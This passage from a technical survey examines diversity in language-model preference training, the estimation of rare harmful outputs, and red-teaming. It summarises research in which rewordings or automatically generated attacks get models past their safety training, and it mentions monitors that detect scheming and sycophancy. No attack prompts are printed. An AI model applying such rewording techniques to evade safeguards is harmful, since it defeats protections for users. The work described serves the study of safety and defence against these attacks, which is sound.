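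In the experiment with invented people, DivPO raised average variety to 54.1%, compared with 8.5% for DPO under the same training regime. The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" is this difference in percentage points. Every valid answer had the same reward, so DivPO used rare valid people as winners and common valid people as losers. It therefore also lowered the probability of good answers, but only ones the model gave too often, such as people called Astrid, who made up more than a tenth of the original model's output. Making common outputs less likely can free probability for rarer ones, as the squeezing calculations showed.

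Lanchantin and colleagues also asked for five words that could appear in a story with a given title. They sampled 100 answers per title and scored them with a reward model. At $\rho = 30\%$, the DivPO model's answers contained 74.6% more distinct words than those of a DPO model, but their average reward was 6.4% lower, and the loss of reward grew as $\rho$ increased. When another model turned the words into one-paragraph stories, those based on DivPO with $\rho = 50\%$ were the most varied but scored slightly below the stories from the model before training.

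### Rewarding quality and variety together

DARLING, a reinforcement-learning method from Li and colleagues, rewards both quality and difference in meaning. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it achieved 5.49 distinct answers and a length-controlled win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 2.08 and 48.7% for GRPO. The 70-billion-parameter model ended with 4.26 distinct answers, more than it had before training. When asked where to shop for a leather wallet, the original 70-billion-parameter model suggested Amazon all four times. After training, it suggested Bellroy twice, and Fossil and Coach once each.

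The reward for variety doesn't account for all of this improvement. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as DARLING does, alone raised GRPO's win rate to 52.6%, so more than half of the 6.4-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 could come from this change. It doesn't explain the increase in variety, since GRPO without the division gave only 2.28 distinct answers.

The benefit also depends on the task. On the creative-writing prompts in a newer version of Arena-Hard, DARLING won 68.8% of comparisons and GRPO 61.1%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, DARLING scored 31.1% and GRPO 33.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

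### Changing the goal of the training

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change the KL penalty itself. The penalty is the difference between two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is large when the policy gives answers that the reference model finds improbable, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ is large when the policy spreads its probability widely. The standard penalty gives both the same weight, $\beta$. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps $\beta$ for the cross-entropy and uses a separate weight $\alpha$ for the entropy. (It has no connection with the $\alpha$ for raters' bias.) The best policy becomes

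$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\alpha\big)$$

When $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, starting odds of 9 to 1 between equally good answers become 3 to 1. A larger $\alpha$ also reduces the effect of differences in reward, so poor answers become more likely too.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead. They set a threshold for a good answer and use the most probable answer above it as an anchor. Every other answer above the threshold gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus of $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the anchor's starting probability to its own. If y1 is the anchor and starts nine times as probable as y9, y9's reward rises from 0.75 to $0.90 + 0.1 \times \log 9 \approx 1.12$. The bonus exactly cancels y9's lower starting probability, so the best policy gives the two answers equally often.

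*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the usual aim of maximising average reward and describes a KL penalty as only a partial remedy. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rarer outcomes get more reinforcement. Without a KL penalty, the resulting policy produces each outcome with probability proportional to its reward.

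The table applies these rules to two cases with $\beta = 0.1$. In both, the model initially gives y1 90% of the time and one other answer 10% of the time. The figures show how often it would give the other answer after perfect training:

| Method | y9, the question (reward 0.75) | y8, the omission (reward 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL penalty | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Soft Preference Learning, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 14% | 4.3% |
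| Anchored rewards, threshold 0.7 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Reward divided by probability | 45% | 36% |

Dividing by probability works well if bad answers get a reward of zero, as wrong answers in mathematics often do. If answers get graded preference scores instead, dividing by probability would leave the dangerous answer far too common. Anchored rewards do best here, but only because the threshold falls between the two scores. With a threshold of 0.4, the model would give y8 half the time.

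In the experiment with the digits 1 and 2, many runs with anchored rewards learned to give both digits almost equally often. The results for chat are more mixed. On creative requests, the better of two versions gave 4.62 distinct answers, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, a difference of just under two standard errors. An embedding-based measure of variety showed no gain. In one of two tests on designing drug molecules, the method found more high-scoring molecules than the original algorithm (6,834 against 6,569). Its molecules fell into fewer structurally distinct groups (about 59 against 67), but that difference was within the margin of error.

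One reason may be that the method equalises the probability of individual answers rather than of response modes. If y1, y2 and y9 all count as good, each gets a third of the probability, so the careful explanations together get two thirds. A mode with more possible wordings therefore still has an advantage. *Rewarding the Rare*, by Hu and colleagues, and DARLING avoid this in principle by grouping answers first, but they depend on the quality of the groups.

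### When the minority is a group of people

An uncommon answer is one that a model rarely gives. This is different from a minority preference, which few people hold, though the two can coincide. Everybody might like y9 even though the model seldom gives it, and a minority might dislike an answer that the model gives all the time.

A single averaged score can't distinguish these cases. y9's reward of 0.75 could mean that everyone rates it 0.75, or that three quarters of people rate it 1 and the rest rate it 0. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements for each example in part of their dataset. They found that reward models and judge models matched human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, even when the answers' overall quality was similar.

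Training then exaggerates the majority's view. Slocum and colleagues consider a population in which 80% prefer one answer and 20% another. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores the majority's answer $\log 4$ higher. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the best policy favours that answer by $4^{10}$ to 1 and gives it 99.9999% of the time. Even a split of 55% to 45% becomes 88% to 12%. At $\alpha = 1$, their method would reproduce the 80–20 split, apart from the influence of the reference model. In practice, they found that settings much closer to ordinary DPO worked better. At $\alpha = 0.12$, the value for their main mathematics results, the minority's answer would appear only about once in 100,000 attempts.

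*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that no single reward can represent groups with different preferences. It gives each group $u$ its own reward function and trains the policy to help whichever group is worst served:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; F_u(\pi) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward that group $u$ would give the policy's answers. The idea comes from a rule in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, by which society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible.

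For example, suppose 80% of people rate the explanation about ibuprofen 0.9 and the question 0.6. The other 20% take several medicines and find the general explanation of little use, so they rate it 0.3 and the question 0.9. If we ignore the KL penalty on the max–min rule and assume equal starting probabilities for the other policies, the results are:

| Policy | How often the model explains | Majority's average rating | Minority's average rating | Overall average |
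|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | Almost always | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| In proportion to preferences | 80% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Max–min | 33% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Suited to each person | As each person prefers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The max–min policy more than doubles the minority's rating but lowers the majority's by 0.20. The policy would be the same if the minority were 1% of the population, because the rule doesn't depend on the size of the groups. Giving varied answers at random doesn't solve the problem either, since many people will get the answer they like less. Where a model can learn what a person needs, adapting to that person is better than any fixed mixture.

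Semantic clustering can't find these groups because it sorts answers, not people. To find them, a developer needs to know which raters gave which judgements, or at least to infer the groups from patterns of disagreement. Even a perfect method for keeping y9 among the answers the model can give would not determine who should receive it.

### Where one answer is right or safe

Narrowing the range of answers can be what a developer wants. When a user asks for the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen under given conditions, a wider spread of doses means more mistakes. Suppose 20% of raters prefer an answer with the wrong dose. A policy that represents preferences in proportion would give that answer 20% of the time, while ordinary preference training would almost eliminate it. A real disagreement about style could produce identical votes, so the right treatment depends on why people disagree. Slocum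 and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset and that much of the disagreement is probably noise, which favouring the majority helps to remove.

In their mathematics tests, they sampled up to 128 solutions per problem and checked whether any was correct. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and when only one attempt was allowed. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, Soft Preference Learning was ahead by 10% after 128 attempts and needed only 84 to match DPO's result after 128. Variety is useful when the usual approach fails and someone can recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones. A person who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen normally gets one answer and may have no way to check it.

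The two aims don't always conflict. On four sets of competition mathematics problems, DARLING improved on GRPO with a 4-billion-parameter model by 3.5 percentage points on a single attempt and 7.6 points over 128 attempts. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points. A program checked the final answers, so an unusual solution earned nothing unless its answer was correct. The equivalent for medical advice would be to let the model vary between explaining the interaction and asking about the person's medicine, but to give no reward to answers that leave the interaction out. A preference score doesn't do this if it gives 0.50 to y8, which omits it.

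## Which behaviours does sampling fail to find at all?

Clustering can only group answers that have already been sampled. If none of the nine sampled answers had left out the drug interaction, no selector could have chosen a negative example with that fault, however good its embeddings.

If each sample produces a response mode with probability $p$, the chance that the mode appears at least once among $N$ independent samples is

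$$1-(1-p)^N$$

For pools of 32 answers, the size Gupta and colleagues used, this gives:

| Probability of the mode | Chance that it is in the pool | Expected occurrences in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 50,000 |
| 1% | 28% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1,000 |

A developer who wanted a 95% chance of seeing the 0.1% mode would need to sample about 3,000 answers to the same prompt. The absence of a fault from a pool of 32 answers is also weak evidence that the fault is rare, because even a fault with a probability of almost 9% has a 5% chance of appearing in none of them.

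The temperature of 0.8 in the AMPO experiments makes rare modes even harder to find. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a mode depends on one choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1%. At a temperature of 0.8, the 1% falls to 0.3%, and the chance that the mode enters the pool falls from 28% to 10%. If users later run the model at a temperature of 1, the mode will make up about three times as large a share of responses as it did in the training pools.

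### Faults that depend on the prompt

If developers sampled 32 answers to each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, they would collect about two million answers. A fault with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each answer would turn up on about 2,000 prompts, and the model could learn from those cases to avoid it on the rest. If the fault could occur on only ten of the prompts, at the same rate, there would be a 27% chance of seeing it at all.

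AMPO makes limited use of the first situation because it clusters each prompt's answers separately, so it cannot detect that outliers in 2,000 different pools share a fault. Whether each outlier becomes a negative depends on how its pool happens to divide into clusters.

Some faults occur only on inputs unlike any training prompt. A model might recognise a drug interaction when a user mentions "blood-pressure medicine" but miss it when the user gives an obscure brand name. If no training prompt contains such a name, the fault may have practically no chance of appearing in any pool. The developer then needs different prompts, because drawing more answers to the existing ones won't help.

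A small change of wording can make a rare harmful response much more likely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully less than once in a million tries. With the most effective of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. That rewording was not typical, but they found shifts of several orders of magnitude for many requests.

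### What repeated rounds leave behind

When developers draw fresh answers after each update, successful training makes a fault harder to find. Suppose training cuts a fault's probability to a fifth each time the fault becomes a negative:

| Successful rounds so far | Probability of the fault | Chance that it is in the next pool of 32 | Expected occurrences in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 81% | 50,000 |
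| 1 | 1% | 28% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 6% | 2,000 |

After two successful rounds, the fault would turn up in only one pool in 16, so training on this prompt would rarely make the fault rarer still. If later updates made it more likely again, it would also appear in the pools more often. Fresh sampling therefore partly corrects itself, but the fault would probably persist at a low rate.

Sampling is less likely to miss a fault that many prompts share. A fault with a 0.2% chance of appearing in each answer, across 64,000 prompts, would still appear in about 4,000 pools. If each round uses different prompts, as in the three-round MPO experiment, there may be only one round in which to find a fault that occurs on a single prompt. The AMPO experiments kept the starting model's answers throughout, so the negative examples stayed in the pool, but faults that emerged during training couldn't enter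 it.

The same process has no such correction for good answers. Once y9 stops appearing, a method such as DivPO can't choose it as the winner, and its probability can keep falling.

Angell and colleagues' results suggest that rare faults survive in finished models. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without using any tricks to get round the training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable next token, but when they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

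An automatic judge labelled the harmful answers, and its mistakes could inflate these numbers. If a judge flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a perfectly safe model. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that this judge flags safe answers less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers. The experiment also doesn't compare the models with earlier versions, so it can't show how much safety training reduced the harmful answers.

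### Estimating what is too rare to sample

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues' cheaper method is *importance sampling*, which draws answers from a different model that gives harmful ones more often and then corrects for the difference. They create this second model by *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the original model's internal state to make harmful answers more likely. If $q$ is the steered model's probability and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

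$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the steered model once in five. If steering makes every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely, each one counts as 1/2,000 of an answer. Among 500 steered answers, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimated rate is about 1 in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, the chance of seeing even one harmful answer would be only 5%.

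In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling to match its results. It requires access to the model's parameters and depends on the judge. It can also miss harms that steering doesn't make more likely.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackle a different part of the problem. They start with a few hundred prompts and forecast the worst case among many thousands. For each prompt they measure the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer shows the behaviour of interest. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually high and low values, suggests that for many distributions

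$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fit them to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the small sample. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. In base 10, the negative logarithm falls from 4 to 3, so it shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts. The next two values are 2.25 and 1.69. The forecast is therefore that the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce the behaviour about once in 178 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 49.

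The extreme-value method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts per substance. It used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Fitting a log-normal curve to all the prompts gave an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

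In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Pools of 32 answers would be less useful for this, because a prompt with a 0.1% elicitation probability would usually produce no answers with the keyword.

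Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and always to more prompts of the same kind. The forecasts don't cover users who change their behaviour, or a fault that depends on a different kind of prompt. They are also fitted to only ten points, so they vary with which prompts happen to be sampled.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask whether a developer can estimate the probability of an output without finding a single example of it. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. They estimated the probability that a random input would make the model choose a given token. They tested tiny models of one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words. They used about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities,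 which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger the token. The other two use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation vector into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may trigger the token even if no real case did. QLD works only to the extent that the two parts vary independently.

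The search methods did best, followed by QLD. The fourth method, which fits a normal distribution, hardly beat guessing the same value for every token. Wu and Hilton are still interested in activations because a search can fail even when the probability is easy to estimate. For example, if a model output a cryptographic hash of its input, we couldn't find an input that gives a chosen hash, but we could estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

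In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated these tests and looked more closely at the errors. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero, while QLD's estimates tended to be too high. Parulekar and Liu also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which a developer couldn't do in practice.

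Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, nine successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance combine into a one-in-a-billion event, and every step is common enough to measure. The estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more, and they depend on how well a fitted distribution describes the activations. QLD can still be the better choice if underestimating a danger is much worse than overestimating it.

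All this work on activations concerns single tokens in very small models, and a missing warning in a 200-word answer is much harder to define. All these methods also require the developer to specify the behaviour first, with a judge, a keyword or a token. The methods can show how common a known fault is, but they don't discover faults nobody has thought of.

### Searching beyond ordinary samples

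The simplest way to get more unusual answers is to raise the temperature. In the example with two tokens, a temperature of 1.5 raises the rarer mode's probability from 1% to 4.5%, and its chance of entering a pool of 32 from 28% to 77%. But temperature applies to every token. If each token in a 200-token answer has a 0.01% chance of being nonsense at a temperature of 1, 2% of answers contain some nonsense. At 1.5, about 35% do. A higher temperature finds more of the modes that the model already gives occasionally, but it also produces many broken answers, which a clustering algorithm may group as new modes.

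Prompts that ask for variety, such as Verbalized Sampling, avoid some of this damage. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) gives the model a different behavioural instruction for each training sample, then trains it to produce the successful answers without the instruction. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the instructions alone didn't seem to increase the share of problems that the untrained model could solve at least once in 256 attempts, which suggests that they mainly bring out approaches the model already had. Answers to such prompts also can't show how common a mode is, because restoring variety is different from reproducing a particular distribution, as *Sample What You Say* (2026) points out.

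Reinforcement learning can make a rare answer common, but normally only if the model already gives it occasionally. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing an exact film quotation. A model that started at 3.5% reached 99.9%, one that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that never produced the quotation in 10,000 tries still never produced it after training. The models also differed in other ways, but when Clay and colleagues first used ordinary fine-tuning to raise the second model's starting rate to 14%, reinforcement learning took it to 98.7%.

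Partial credit can help when a model's starting success rate is low. Rewarding the second model for text close to the quotation raised its success rate to nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, another model's success rate rose from 4% to 10% with a reward for the right answer only, and to 92% with credit for intermediate steps. Some of its solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution. This is reasonable evidence that training can build new modes, but somebody has to know what a step in the right direction looks like, and a developer looking for unknown faults doesn't know that.

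An *exploration bonus* adds to the reward of answers that are unusual, without specifying what they should contain. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure this with the model's own hidden states, the vectors it computes while it processes a text. If $h_i$ is the average vector for answer $i$, the bonus is proportional to

$$h_i^\top \Big(\lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top\Big)^{-1} h_i$$

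where the sum runs over all answers to the prompt, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The bonus is large if few other answers have vectors in a similar direction. Suppose that each of the four ibuprofen modes has its own direction, at right angles to the others, and that all vectors have length 1. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer in a mode with $n$ members gets $1/(n+1)$. This is 0.50 for y9, 0.33 for the careful pair and for the pair with the omission, and 0.20 for the useless answers. The bonus favours rare modes whether they are good or bad, so the rest of the reward has to tell them apart.

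Tuyls and colleagues first used this measure to choose a varied subset from a large pool. In a test on artificial proteins, they checked an average of 6.7 candidates before finding a plausible one, compared with 240 when choosing at random from the same 2,048. Like clustering, however, this method can only find answers that are already in the pool. The measure gave no benefit for pools sampled at a temperature of 1.5, probably because incoherent answers looked novel.

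Adding the bonus to GRPO can change which responses enter later pools. Ordinary GRPO made a 7-billion-parameter model more likely to solve mathematics problems in a few attempts, but the model without GRPO training did better when both had many attempts. The bonus largely removed this disadvantage. On one competition set, the model trained with the bonus did as well in 80 attempts as the model trained with ordinary GRPO did in 256. It also did better over many attempts than a model trained with a different rule, which rewards correct answers more when they are improbable under the current model. That rule directly reinforces only correct answers that have already appeared.

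The answers from Tuyls and colleagues' trained model were also less probable under the original model. They take this as a sign of new behaviour, and it may be, but unusual wording would also make answers less probable. The trained model's success over many attempts may mostly come from keeping approaches that GRPO would have lost.

A more direct test is to count the problems that the trained model can solve and the original can't. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) did this for a model that searches documents, allowing 64 attempts per question. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions that the original couldn't and failed one that the original could solve. Another run added a bonus for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved, and that model gained four questions and lost three. The counts are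 small and the two runs used different amounts of computation, so this is only weak evidence that novelty bonuses don't always help a model solve more questions.

Later work tries to limit the side effects. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) measures novelty by training a small network to imitate a fixed random one on the language model's hidden states. The small network imitates poorly on unfamiliar states, and its error serves as the bonus. It keeps learning throughout the run, so an answer gradually stops counting as new. Tuyls and colleagues, by contrast, compare only the answers in the current group. A separate student model is meant to benefit from the exploration without copying its excesses, and it outperformed the original model even when the bonus was very large. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adapts Tuyls and colleagues' bonus to tasks without checkable answers.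 These tasks are closer to medical advice, but their rewards are less reliable for distinguishing a new insight from a new mistake.

A fault that appears in 0.1% of answers may not be easy to remove, even if a developer finds it through a special prompt or a high temperature, because using such an improbable answer as a negative risks Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect.

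## Does covering more modes make a model more robust?

In the abstract of the AMPO paper, Gupta and colleagues call the modes that their method finds crucial for "robust alignment", but they don't define "robust". The word could refer to at least four properties, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

| Meaning of "robust" | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|
| Stable quality across sampling settings | Answers stay equally good as the temperature changes, and the model still gives several good kinds of answer |
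| Good behaviour on unfamiliar prompts | Faults are rare on kinds of prompt absent from training |
| Resistance to hostile prompts | Attacks of kinds absent from training seldom succeed, and the model doesn't refuse more harmless requests |
| Resistance to errors in the reward model | After training on deliberately wrong scores, the model still does well on an independent check, such as a review by experts |

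A model can have one of these properties without the others. It might explain a drug interaction with ibuprofen equally well at every sampling temperature but miss it when a user calls the drug by an obscure brand name.

Gupta and colleagues directly test only the first property. Their three main benchmarks measure how well a model follows ordinary instructions, and the preprint contains no safety test. They name only one benchmark, AlpacaEval, in the abstract of the ICML version. In a summary for general readers, they write that the model learns what makes an answer "unclear, vague, or subtly misleading". That describes y7 well, but the benchmark scores don't show how often the trained models give such answers.

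### AMPO's temperature test

Gupta and colleagues measured AlpacaEval 2 scores at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Scores generally fell as the temperature rose, but they report that models trained with Coreset and Opt-Select were less sensitive to the change than models trained with BottomK or SimPO's best-versus-worst pairs. They almost certainly varied the temperature at which the trained models answered the benchmark questions, not the one used to generate the training pool, because at a temperature of 0 all 32 answers in a pool would be the same and a selector would have no choice to make.

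The test is relevant to minority modes. Suppose a model's answer depends on a single choice, which at a temperature of 1 leads to a careful answer 80% of the time and a dangerous omission 20% of the time. The omission appears in 6% of answers at a temperature of 0.5 and never at 0. A model with bad minority modes therefore gets worse as the temperature rises. If Coreset had suppressed more of these modes than BottomK did, its scores should fall less as the temperature rises, and Gupta and colleagues found that they did.

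But the scores would also hold up if training had removed the good minority modes. A model that gives y1 99.9% of the time scores almost the same at every temperature, and so does one that gives y1 half the time and y9 the other half. Coreset can reject a good answer that is the only one in its cluster, so some loss of variety is plausible. Counting the different kinds of good answer at a temperature of 1 would help tell the two explanations apart, but the published comparison covers only win rates.

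Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral 7B with MPO, which doesn't cluster answers. The length-controlled win rate was highest at a temperature of 0, at about 20.5%, and fell as the temperature rose. MPO stayed ahead of DPO and InfoNCA at every temperature, but that doesn't show it is less sensitive to temperature, because a method can stay ahead while its score falls just as fast as the others.

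### Safety training on varied prompts

Safety researchers have also studied whether varied training data makes a model more robust, but they have mostly varied the prompts. In *red-teaming*, people or programs look for prompts that make a model misbehave. Developers can then train the model to refuse them.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) describes an automatic search for hostile prompts, which are stored in a grid. Each cell stands for a combination of features, such as a category of risk and a style of attack, and one run can produce hundreds of different prompts. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which presents the same method, argues that safety training needs data varied enough to protect a model against a wide range of attacks.

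The grid groups prompts roughly as clustering groups answers. Its categories reflect differences that the developers care about, whereas clustering by embedding may group texts by topic or phrasing. But the developers have to choose the categories in advance, which *Rainbow Teaming* lists as a limitation. The grid therefore has no cell for a kind of failure that nobody has thought of, while clustering could in principle reveal one.

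Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, tested whether varied prompts lead to better safety training. They generated 1,024 hostile prompts with each of six automatic methods and had the small chat model Gemma-2b-it write refusals. They then trained six copies of Gemma, each on the refusals to one method's prompts, and tested every copy on prompts from all six methods.

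The most robust copy was the one trained on prompts from Lee and colleagues' own method, which is designed to produce prompts that are both varied and successful. This copy resisted prompts from the other methods based on reinforcement learning better than any other copy, while the other copies could not defend against prompts from Lee and colleagues' method. The paper shows the failure rates in a chart but doesn't give the figures in the text.

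The six sets of prompts differed in success rate as well as variety. Lee and colleagues found that their own method's prompts drew a toxic answer from the original Gemma 85% of the time. Three of the other methods succeeded between 4% and 18% of the time, and one never did, so those training sets contained few real weaknesses to correct. The fairest comparison is with a method that only maximised success. Its prompts worked 98% of the time but were almost identical, and the copy trained on them was less robust than the one trained on Lee and colleagues' prompts.

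This is decent evidence that variety matters. The near-identical prompts also seem to have exploited a quirk of one model. They never worked on nine of ten other models, while the varied prompts worked 23% to 77% of the time on each of the ten. The study used the same classifier to reward successful attacks and to judge the trained models, so some of the advantage could come from the classifier's errors. Scores on six tests of general ability hardly changed after the safety training, but these tests don't measure needless refusals.

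In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained one model, without examples of known attacks, to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama would answer them. They then trained Llama to refuse the successful rewrites. As a control, they put another copy of Llama through the same process with attacks from a single fixed family.

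Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the models on five families of attack absent from the main model's training, using 100 harmful requests from each of two collections. Each answer scored 0 if the model refused and up to 1 if it gave convincing and specific harmful information. The average score fell by 43.2% after training on the varied attacks. They report that the control, trained on a single family, did not generalise to these attacks.

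The results for some attack families differed greatly from the average. For attacks that adapt to the model's refusals over several turns, the score fell by only 20% to 28%. For another family, it rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on one of the collections.

The side effects of this training depend on the measure. The model refused none of 100 harmless prompts, but these came from the same dataset as the harmless examples in its training. A model that needlessly refused 3% of such prompts would have about a 5% chance of refusing none of 100. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, refusals increased. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, a drop about three times as large as the gap between the best and worst scores in AMPO's benchmark table. Some of the gain in safety may therefore have come from making the model less useful for ordinary tasks.

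More varied training data doesn't always help. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studies guard models, which check for signs that another model is misbehaving. It compares a single guard model trained on many kinds of failure with a combination of more narrowly trained ones. Training on varied data reliably improved detection of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, but it made little difference to detection of some other kinds of failure or made it worse.

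A model does not always need examples of every fault. In an experiment with Gemma-3-27B-IT, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that training only on hostile prompts reduced a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken views, from 1.00 to 0.42. The suggested reason is that handling hostile prompts and avoiding sycophancy both involve resisting confident but misleading pressure. But when two faults require opposite corrections, training on one can make the other worse. For example, a model that learns never to omit a drug warning might start adding unnecessary warnings.

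### Many prompts or many answers

AMPO varies the rejected answers to each prompt but does not change the prompts. Another answer to the ibuprofen question shows more of what the model does in a familiar situation, whereas a new prompt would put it in a new one. Covering more answers to familiar prompts can therefore make a model safer with an unfamiliar brand name only if what it learns carries over.

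*CHASE* shows how hard it can be to find varied answers to hostile prompts. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, but Markasserithodi and colleagues found very few. Llama refused most direct requests and complied with most of the successful rewrites, so nearly all the answers to any one prompt got similar rewards. After GRPO, Llama refused 48% of the rewrites in the training set. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled more answers at a temperature of 1.5, kept the best refusal to each prompt, and had another model write refusals where sampling had found none.

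AMPO would work poorly on hostile prompts that the model rarely refuses. If a model refuses a particular prompt 1% of the time, 72% of pools of 32 sampled responses will contain no refusal. AMPO would then train the model towards the highest-scored harmful answer and away from several others, however well its selection covered the pool.

The closest evidence on variety among answers comes from *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which compares three levels of fine-tuning on example answers before reinforcement learning. Light fine-tuning gave more varied answers and led to the best balance between safety and avoiding needless refusals. Heavy fine-tuning came second, and too little fine-tuning did worst.

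This fits the idea that varied answers help safety training, but it doesn't test coverage. The amount of fine-tuning affects more than the variety of answers. The paper also measures variety by the average and best reward among eight answers to each harmless prompt, but answers in the same response mode can differ in reward.

### The best case for covering answers

In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues argue that coverage can help when the reward model is noisy or when the model has "rare but severe failure modes". The argument is reasonable. They promise experiments to support it, but those in the paper test neither condition.

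Suppose a pool of 32 answers contains 20 useless ones, 11 good ones and a fluent one that recommends ten times the right dose. If the dangerous answer has a middling score, BottomK with four negatives will choose four useless answers. Coreset will choose the dangerous answer as a negative if it has a cluster to itself. The model would then get direct feedback on that answer, which selection by score alone would not provide.

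Coverage can also limit the effect of a mistake that the reward model makes repeatedly. Suppose it wrongly gives the lowest scores to every answer that begins with a question, and the pool contains five such answers. BottomK would choose all four of its negatives from these good answers. If the five formed one cluster, Coreset would reject only one of them. If all four negatives had equal weight, these answers would then receive a quarter of the downward push instead of all of it.

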